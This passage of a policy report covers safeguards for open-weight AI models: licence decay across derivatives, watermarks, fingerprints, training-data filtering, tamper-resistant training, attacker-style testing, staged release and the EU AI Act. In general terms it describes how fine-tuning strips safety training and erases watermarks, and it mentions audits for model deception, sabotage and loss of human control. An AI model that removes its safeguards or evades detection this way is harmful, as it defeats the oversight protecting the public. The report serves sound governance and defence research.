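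The restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that when a model goes into an application, licences written specifically for machine learning survived in only 4.2 per cent of cases. It advises rights holders who need compliance to add contracts or control who can download the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* analyses 500 model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, and argues that they need to work together with licences and acceptable-use policies.

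### How far restrictions survive in derivatives

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of this problem, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. In October 2025, they collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face and extracted about a million links between models and the models they were made from. They then identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

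They first measured the share of descendants that still publicly carried a restriction, which halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a fifth would still carry one after three steps, for example after one person fine-tunes a model, another combines the result with a different model, and a third compresses it for a smaller computer.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from the public record which restrictions applied to a model. An outsider could do so for 38 per cent of models one step from the original, 26 per cent at six steps and 9 per cent at seven. The share did not fall steadily, and was sometimes above half at two to four steps. They define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which this share is 20 per cent or less, which puts it at seven.

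The figure for the first step seems more important than the horizon. An outsider already can't tell what rules apply to about six in ten direct descendants, and if the cut-off were 40 per cent instead of 20, the horizon would be one step. The two measures also differ in meaning, because a derivative with a clear MIT licence may count as auditable even though the original restriction no longer appears on its page.

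For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a public collection of Python software packages, and scored each licence by how strongly it requires people to share derived software on the same terms. Among packages that depended on software with the strictest licences, the average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. They attribute the difference between packages and models to how people reuse them. A package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas the maker of a derived model has to choose to repeat the restrictions. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because duties to share code differ from bans on harmful uses and have a much longer history.

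Xu and colleagues also simulated remedies. Requiring derivatives to inherit their ancestors' restrictions did not move the horizon when the platform enforced the rule for half or fewer of the models with missing licences. Many of these models have no ancestor with a clear licence, so they have no restrictions to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, and with 75 per cent enforcement the horizon moved to about 20 steps on average. But the simulated platform treated models as restricted if nobody could establish their terms, so part of the improvement comes from that default.

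The study also covers only one platform at one time and leaves out repositories with restricted access, where developers may enforce their terms more carefully. It measures what the public record shows, but a restriction may still legally bind someone whose model page doesn't mention it. It doesn't count violations, and a model's licence record, whether complete or missing restrictions, doesn't show whether anyone has misused the model.

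### Watermarks in a model's output

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in what a model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green" set of tokens, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that set. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a fraction *γ* of all tokens is green, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *γT* of them. The detector measures how far the actual count *G* departs from this:

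*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

For example, if a quarter of tokens are green, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50. A text with 90 has a *z* of about 6.5, which is extremely unlikely by chance.

Closed providers are starting to mark text on a large scale because of European transparency rules. Anthropic has begun marking Claude's output worldwide, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). OpenAI plans to mark text and code its models generate in the EU, according to Bonk (2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

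*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains why open models need a different kind of watermark. The software that picks the tokens usually adds the watermark, and people who run their own copy of a model can use software that doesn't. The developer therefore has to build the watermark into the weights, where it must survive the changes people make. The paper tested the existing methods and found that none survived all the common changes.

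Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, have since done better with a watermark that alters only the model's last layer, which scores the possible next tokens. They tested it on two small models, with the detector set to flag one unmarked text in a hundred by mistake. The detector caught nearly all marked passages of 200 tokens, and compressing the models made almost no difference. After another model paraphrased the passages, the detector caught 91 per cent from one model and 79 per cent from the other. After they fine-tuned one of the models to follow instructions, the detector still caught all the news-style text but only about 70 per cent of the answers to instructions. Longer fine-tuning weakened every watermark they tried.

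Their method also requires the developer to keep the original last layer secret, so it can't protect models whose unmarked weights are already public, and other people have to ask the developer to check a text. An error rate of one in a hundred is also too high for many purposes. A university that checked 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 100.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found a steeper loss with a different kind of watermark. Fine-tuning on a subject such as mathematics cut detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on that subject and 28–40 per cent on others. To help the watermark survive merging, in which people blend the weights of several models, they repeatedly blended the watermarked model with an unmarked one during training and adjusted the watermarked model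 until the blend carried the watermark too. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging method.

These results matter to companies that build on open models. Under the EU's code of practice on marking, a company may rely on a mark supplied by the model's developer but remains responsible for compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A company whose own fine-tuning erases the mark has to find another way to comply.

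When a watermark survives, it is evidence that a text came from a particular model or one of its derivatives, but it doesn't identify who ran the model. A text without a watermark could have come from a person, an unmarked model or a marked model that someone has changed.

### Fingerprints that identify a model

A fingerprint helps show that one model descends from another. Investigators who have both sets of weights can look for similarities that independent training would be very unlikely to produce. If they can only send questions to the suspect model, they look for telltale answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that working from answers alone remains difficult.

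Many fingerprints use features the model already has, so they can work on models that are already public. A good fingerprint has to persist in derivatives without appearing in unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that extensive further training, or removing whole parts of a model, can change the weights enough to make comparisons unreliable.

Recent tests of fingerprints are more encouraging than those of watermarks. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested its method on five base models and about 700 suspect models, and reports only rare failures, typically with derivatives whose general quality had declined. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint that the developer adds before release by training the model to organise its conclusions about a chosen subject in characteristic ways. The method confirmed ownership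 in all 57 cases tested, with no false positives among the unmarked models.

Much of the research on model fingerprints aims to help developers prove that someone has copied their model, which gives some people a motive to cheat. *SELF* (2025) warns that a dishonest accuser can craft questions that make an independently trained model look like a copy. A court or regulator would therefore want a neutral expert to choose the test in advance. A hosting site could also use fingerprints to find undeclared derivatives of a faulty model and warn their makers about the fault.

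In the hospital case, a fingerprint could show that the model a cloud company was running was derived from a particular published one, even if the fine-tuner had renamed it. If the attacker ran a private copy, investigators would have no model to test unless they found the attacker's computer.

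## What can a developer be required to do before release?

When an attacker runs a private copy of a model, nobody else can filter the requests, close an account or read the logs. Lawmakers who want to reduce that danger have to impose most of the developer's duties before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. The developer can then choose what the model learns, try to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning, test the model, let outsiders test it, and record the results. After that, it can publish the weights at once, in stages or not at all.

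A safety test covers only the version tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, notes that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training. A model that passes its tests may therefore have derivatives that would fail them. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on his safeguards research at MIT, says that a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" turns up some 7,000 models that people have deliberately stripped of safeguards. Pre-release duties are worth much more if they also cover the ways a model could be modified after release.

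### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to teach it, which takes more data, time and skill.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and removed documents about biological threats from the training data of some of them. A list of telltale terms picked out suspicious documents, and a small AI model then judged which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training. The researchers then played the attacker and fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, using up to 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps. (In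 each step, the computer shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.)

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, reports that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after training. The filtered models also did no worse on unrelated tasks.

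Casper calls the experiment a proof of concept. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models he and his co-authors trained, and a much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. The tests also measured what the models knew about dangerous biology, not whether they could help someone make a weapon. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool.

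Sorting documents accurately is hard when the training set is very large. Suppose a training set has 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous documents and wrongly discards 1 per cent of the rest would miss 1,000 dangerous documents and discard about 100 million harmless ones. Some of those might be papers that would have made the model useful to vaccine researchers. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet established which training material produces which abilities.

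Filtering pretraining data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much biological knowledge consists of specific protocols, conditions and results, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily reason out. Hacking draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful. According to Blanco, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every improvement in later training, during which its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Filtering the base model's data might have done little to prevent this. However, Axios reports that Z.ai also had the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments, so the ability did not emerge entirely on its own.

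A developer has to filter the training data before the main training run, which is the expensive part of building a model. If the filter later turns out to be faulty, the only complete repair is to train the model again. Outsiders can check the result by trying to train the published model on the subjects the filter was meant to exclude.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove from a model that has already learned dangerous things. In one common version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the original to make the same attack less effective. Developers hope that removing the safeguard will eventually take almost as much effort as training a model from scratch.

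Researchers are far from achieving that. The Singapore Consensus reports that the best such defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when another team attacks them, though the papers proposing them often report thousands. Casper, who has worked on these methods himself, puts the figure lower, at a few dozen steps or a couple of hundred at best. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) helps explain the difference. It re-examined two proposed defences and found that small changes in how the testers set up the attack made the defences much less effective, and that the results sometimes contradicted the claim that they were durable at all.

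"Unlearning" is a related method, in which the developer trains a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. Tse and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge, so unlearning had apparently suppressed it without removing it.

A newer idea is to sort a model's abilities into separate parts during training and leave some parts out of the published file. For example, the developer might confine dangerous virology to one module, keep that module for vetted laboratories, and publish the rest. Tse and colleagues cite work on this from Anthropic's alignment blog in July 2026, and say that so far it has worked only at small scale. Its advantage over filtering is that the developer would not have to choose between a model that knows virology and one that doesn't. But the method helps only if the dangerous ability stays inside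 the module. The published part would also have to pass the same test as a filtered model, in which an attacker tries to teach it the missing subject.

Casper also mentions that a developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep a few on its own servers. Nobody could then run the complete model without sending requests to the developer, which could refuse them. But users would lose much of what they want from open weights, such as working offline or keeping secret data in-house. Casper says that making the method secure, efficient and competitive is still an unsolved problem.

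Given this record, a law requiring tamper-resistant training would mostly make developers spend money on protection that an attacker can undo in an afternoon. Lawmakers would do better to require a result, such as a limit on how much dangerous help the model gives after a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning, and let developers choose how to meet it.

### Testing the model as an attacker could change it

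To find out whether a model meets such a standard, the developer has to attack it. A serious test would go roughly like this:

1. The developer states what kind of attacker it has in mind, with what skills, data and budget.
2. It fine-tunes some copies of the model to stop refusing, and others to get better at the dangerous task.
3. It gives these copies the tools an attacker would have, such as web search and the ability to run code.
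4. It measures what they can do, and compares this with what people can already do using other models and tools.
5. It reports the results together with how hard it tried.

Developers often describe the people who might misuse a model only vaguely, or not at all. Zhang examined the safety policies that twelve leading developers had published by April 2026 for what they said about who might use a model for mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Amazon's policy describes a hacker of roughly undergraduate ability. The policy of Magic, a smaller company, describes a talented student with three months and a million dollars of computing. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and NVIDIA describe no attacker, though NVIDIA publishes open weights. Two developers could therefore both truthfully say that they had tested for misuse, even if one had assumed an amateur attacker and the other a professional team.

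Training a model to be better at hacking before testing it matters as much as removing its refusals. Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with hacking or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already give. That test shows what happens when someone removes the refusals, but not what happens when someone also trains the model to be a better hacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The cheaper test may be enough for a model well behind the best, but a well-funded attacker would do the extra training too.

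Even a thorough test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. An attacker may get more from the same weights by spending $1 million where the testers spent $50,000, or by using a better method invented later. The Singapore Consensus says that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously, and that few developers try.

Such tests take a lot of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies this as a particular obstacle to testing the thousands of existing models, along with the variety of designs and the constant arrival of new models. Trials with people are slower, because researchers have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have the model with those who don't. In one trial that Zhang describes, novices using several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices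 with only the internet. That is a better measure of danger than a model's own exam score, though answering questions is still easier than working in a laboratory.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that researchers who design a test should record how much it reveals and how much it costs compared with similar tests. A regulator could then require the cheapest of several equally informative tests.

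This duty is unusually easy to check after release, since anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the attack on the published weights. Checking the developer's numbers before release requires an outsider with early access.

### Audits with full access

In a full-access audit, outside auditors can fine-tune the model and examine its internal calculations before release. Access through a chat window is not enough, because attackers will have the weights. The developer can give the auditors the weights, or keep them on its own machines and let the auditors fine-tune the model there.

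Giving auditors the weights creates some risk of a leak. A leak matters little if the developer publishes the same file a month later, but a great deal if the auditors conclude that nobody should have it. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines avoids this problem but lets the company watch what its auditors do.

CAISI finished its government assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, which gives a rough idea of how long a review before release would take. A three-week delay would be a real disadvantage for an open developer whose main rivals are only three months ahead, but it is short compared with the months that training takes. Auditors could shorten the delay by starting on an early version and then checking only what changed.

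Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work. None found that Inkling would add meaningfully to the dangers of existing open models. This is much better evidence than the company's word alone, but Thinking Machines chose the testers, reported their conclusions itself, and does not say whether they could fine-tune the model. The law could require testers to publish their own report, including what access they had and who paid them.

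### What the developer has to write down

Documentation requires the least extra work of these duties, since a developer that has done the tests already has most of the material. A useful record would include the exact version tested, the assumed attacker, the effort spent, the results, the developer's reasons for judging the release acceptable, and the tests that fine-tuners should repeat.

Current practice is a long way from this. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, complains that Inkling's model card is much shorter than he expects from American laboratories, and that the separate document on training data contains "almost nothing of interest". So the company that tested its model more carefully than most told the public rather little at launch, and explained the tests two weeks later in its essay on safe release. Casper and his co-authors found that the makers of popular open models report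 little that is consistent or detailed about their safeguards, which makes it hard to learn which of the developers' choices lead to harm.

Some details should stay private. A full account of which fine-tuning recipe best trained a model to give weapons advice would help a malicious reader. Zhang accepts that secrecy may reduce this danger, even though it makes a test harder to verify. The developer could publish the findings and give the recipe only to a regulator.

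An outsider can easily see whether the documents exist, and can check claims about what the model does. But only a regulator with the power to ask for internal records could tell whether the developer wrote its reasons for releasing the model before or after making the decision.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

After this testing, someone has to decide how much danger is too much. The most detailed attempt to set rules for that decision is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, so it helped set the standard by which others might judge its own releases. But Z.ai also knows more than most about the practical problems, and the framework is in some respects stricter than one might expect from a company in its position.

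Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things together:

- **Deployment environment** means the settings and rules under which people will use the model. A closed developer can limit these, whereas an open model may end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom, under any country's laws.
- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever might cause the harm, including accidents and faults in the model. Among attackers, the framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the developer itself. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users, so a release has to be safe against the strongest group likely to bother.
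- **Enabling capability** means what the model can do without its safeguards. For an open model, this is the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because companies patch their software quickly or because firms that make DNA to order check what they are asked to make.

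A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should cross it at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because an open model is used in more settings and exposed to more attackers, and its developer cannot intervene after release.

The same limit on risk is stricter for an open model than for a closed one if anyone can remove the open model's safeguards. Suppose officials tolerate 2 successes in every 100 attempts at some kind of attack. If a closed developer's safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, its model meets the limit even if 20 in 100 attempts would succeed without them. The open model meets the limit only if no more than 2 in 100 attempts would succeed without safeguards.

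The difference in thresholds should shrink if the closed developer's safeguards are less effective. By the same calculation, if they stop only half of those attempts, the closed model reaches the limit at 4 successes in 100, hardly more than the open one. Tse and colleagues admit that people have misused closed services and removed closed models' safety training by fine-tuning. Regulators should therefore base any difference in thresholds on how well closed developers' safeguards perform in tests.

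The framework sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has done what it can:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way for people to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers or for approved uses, or offer a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
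| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The rules for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model can handle a moderately dangerous model by checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, but these measures stop working once it publishes the weights. A model can therefore leave the yellow zone safely only if something has changed, such as its safeguards, the evidence about it, or the world's defences.

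Tse and colleagues also propose basing the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one level with them should get standardised tests, and one well behind them needs only light checks. The developer should test again after any important change in the data, the later training, the tools the model can use, or how it is released. This rule would have applied to GLM-5.3, which shared a base model with its predecessor but was much better at hacking.

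The framework's weakest part is that it calls for a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions and gives no formula for combining them. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a dishonest one could nearly always find an argument for the green zone. Tse and colleagues also say that the same model may be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it, but a published file reaches every society. A developer could base its decision on a rich country's defences, and a poorer country whose hospitals run old software would bear the consequences. A regulator could fix these problems, which the framework leaves to others, by specifying which societies developers must consider and setting thresholds for particular tests.

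### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai used this approach before the framework came out. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened it to more people through its hosted service, and finally published the weights. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company at first gave only those partners access to the most sensitive attack features. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws it had identified, with 2,436 entries in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

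Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before. The change is striking because GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in a test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

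Two weeks is very short, however, because the ledger averages nine flaws per project and volunteers maintain many of these projects in their spare time. The value of a staged release depends on how many flaws the maintainers fix, and how many users install the fixes, before attackers get the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October that found GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Releasing a fix, even promptly, can therefore help attackers until users receive it.

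The delay was also shorter than the 22 days between GLM-5.2's release and CAISI's finished assessment. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 is dated 17 September, after Z.ai had released the weights. By the end of that month, Anthropic's researchers had shown that they could easily bypass the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered while they use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

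Z.ai deserves credit for giving defenders a head start and for announcing the delay in advance, so outsiders could easily check whether it kept to its dates. It is harder for them to tell whether Z.ai would have stopped if its partners had reported something alarming. To show that, it would have to say beforehand which findings would postpone the next stage, and let the partners publish what they found.

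### Who has to prove what?

Thinking Machines also favours stages, and explains better than Z.ai what each should achieve. Defenders get early access to patch their systems. They then get hosted fine-tuning, which lets them build their own protective tools while the provider can still monitor use and withdraw access. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals. The public gets a monitored service, which reveals how people try to misuse the model, and the developer might release the weights only after that. At every step the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

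One of the stages the company recommends is hosted fine-tuning, which it sells through a product called Tinker. It says this stage captures most of the benefits of openness. That may be true for a firm adapting a model to its paperwork, but hosted fine-tuning would not have helped the investigators at Hugging Face, who needed a model they could run on secret material without anyone else's permission.

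Thinking Machines did not put Inkling itself through these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were available at launch, while the smaller version had to wait for testing. The company reasoned that Inkling was not among the most capable models and was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open ones. That is a sensible argument for one release, but every later developer can use it too, and the total risk can rise substantially even if each is right that its own model adds little. The essay also leaves open what evidence should move a model to the next stage and what should stop it, and a law would have to specify both.

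*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, puts the burden of proof more firmly on the developer. It argues that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be controlled, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems. A shorter piece from the think tank, *Can open weight models ever be safe*, adds that some weights might in future go only to verified users. This would protect against casual attackers, but a single leak would make the weights public.

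The choice between these positions matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be. An unclear result prevents release of the weights if the developer must show that the model is safe, but allows it if others must show that the model is dangerous. Requiring the developer to show safety makes sense for biology, where even weak signs of danger are a reason to wait. Applying that rule to every capable model would block many harmless releases, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe.

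AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* presses this last objection. It argues that developers of capable open models face vague standards, which regulators and companies have based mainly on the practices of closed laboratories, and that the uncertainty discourages them from releasing models at all. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, agree that existing tests were designed for closed models, but conclude that open models need their own tests. They set out four approaches and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

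Critics of regulation can cite that finding as evidence that the standard is unrealistic, since nearly everyone fails it. But the one family that passed shows that the standard can be met, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines have each tested modified versions of their own models without giving up on publishing them. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. A developer can plan for a demanding test if it knows the attacker, the budget and the passing score in advance.

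### Deciding not to publish

The most drastic duty is to keep the weights private if the results are bad enough. Zhang reports that British and American government bodies have recognised this as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for using it.

Keeping a model's weights private takes no special technique, but the developer has to protect them from theft. It can still recover some of its investment by offering the model as a hosted service. Researchers, small companies and security teams that needed their own copy may lose more. If a competitor soon releases an equally capable model, their wait will have achieved very little.

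Many developers have published safety policies built from "if-then" commitments. If a model crosses a stated threshold, the developer commits to a stated response, such as limiting access or not releasing it. The twelve developers in Zhang's survey did not include Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, so the survey counted no such commitments from the best-known publishers of Chinese open models. Having a policy also doesn't guarantee that a developer will follow it. *Beyond the Binary* criticizes Meta for publishing its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework. It also objects that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous.

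Anyone can see that a model's weights have been published, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer should have withheld them unless the threshold and test results are also public. A regulator could therefore require developers to withhold weights when a measurable test result crosses a set threshold. For example, if a modified copy of the model completes a certain simulated attack more often than a fixed rate, the developer would have to keep the weights private until an outside auditor confirmed that the result was wrong or that defences had caught up. The developer would also have to repeat the test before publishing, since better tools can make an old model more dangerous in the meantime.

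## How does European Union law treat open models?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on a developer that supplies a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository counts as supplying it, and the provider is the developer, not the site that hosts the file.

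The Act has one open-source exemption for models and another for AI systems. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

### The exemption for systems

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with large exceptions. The Act still applies to systems that are high-risk, that do something Article 5 prohibits, or that have transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". It covers a free program that sorts holiday photos but not one that ranks job applicants, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses.

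People who publish free components other than general-purpose models get a separate exemption. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, they don't have to supply information to the companies that build on their work, though lawmakers encourage them to publish model cards.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the amendment banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. The bans also cover open-source systems, because Article 2(12) doesn't exempt prohibited ones. This matters because fake sexual images are the clearest documented harm from open models. Someone who publishes a ready-made tool for making them is an obvious target. Because the bans apply to systems,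 not models, it is less clear how far they reach the developer of a general image model that someone else adapts.

### Which duties an open model escapes

The exemption for general-purpose models is narrower, and removes only some of the duties:

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
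| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The first two exemptions come from Article 53(2) and the third from Article 54(6). The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no amendments as of 27 July 2026, so the Omnibus did not change the first two.

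The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce the Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license* states that freely licensed software can contribute to research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information has already been highly transparent.

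The second reason for the exemption is that nobody should have to file what they have already published. That reason doesn't quite fit the exemption, because the technical documentation for the authorities has to cover how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and none of this is visible in the weights. Lawmakers kept the duties on training data and copyright because, as *Recital 104* of the AI Act points out, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or about compliance with copyright law. They could have required a short report on safety tests for the same reason, but they did not.

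### What the Commission counts as open

The Act doesn't define a free and open-source licence in detail, so the July 2025 guidelines are important. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without payment. It may require people to credit the developer or share derivatives on the same terms. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require a further licence once a product has a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

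Developers can place some safety restrictions on an open model without losing its exemption under European Union law. A licence may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, by contrast, users must be free to use a system for any purpose. A developer may also verify users before letting them download the weights, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

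To qualify for the exemption, a developer must not make money from access to the model. Read literally, Recital 103 of the AI Act would deny the exemption to a developer that sold technical support for its model. The European Commission's guidelines are less strict, and allow a developer to sell optional support, extensions or a premium version if people can still use the open model freely. The developer loses the exemption if users have to buy support to make the model work, if they must pay for commercial or large-scale use, or if the model is available only on the developer's own site, which charges a fee or shows paid advertisements.

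Collecting personal data counts as a kind of payment unless the developer uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. A download form that checks identities to keep out attackers could qualify for this exception, but not if it also adds everyone to a marketing list.

The developer also has to publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, including its capabilities, its limitations and what they need to build it into a product, but not the training data or code. In *Open Source and AI*, inno3 criticises this as a minimal definition that guarantees neither access to the data nor any practical chance of reproducing the model, and warns that it leaves room for open-washing. It gives Meta's LLaMA as an example of a supposedly open model with restrictive terms. Meta's licence fails the guidelines' test because it requires very large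 companies to ask for separate permission, so the guidelines address the complaint about restrictive terms but not the one about data.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Under Recital 104, once a model presents systemic risk, being transparent and openly licensed isn't a sufficient reason to exempt its developer from the Act's obligations. This is consistent with the rest of the exemption, because publishing a model may replace some paperwork but doesn't reduce the danger the model poses.

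A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished. It can argue that the model is an exception because it isn't among the most advanced. It can't use the model's safeguards to argue for an exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that the risk is absent. This seems right, especially for open models, because people who download them can remove the safeguards.

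The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model, so a developer can't restart the count of operations by renaming an improved version. Under that rule, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base as GLM-5.2, would not be a new model. But the counting rules leave a loophole for distillation. A developer that distils a model from a stronger one doesn't have to count the operations used to train the stronger model, and counts those used to generate the stronger model's answers only if the answers are not public. To cover a capable distilled model below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate it.

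### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides them. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may get more requests for information.

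The Code's safety and security chapter has no general exemption for open models. A signatory sets out in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests for four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It has to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities. By the time it releases the model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

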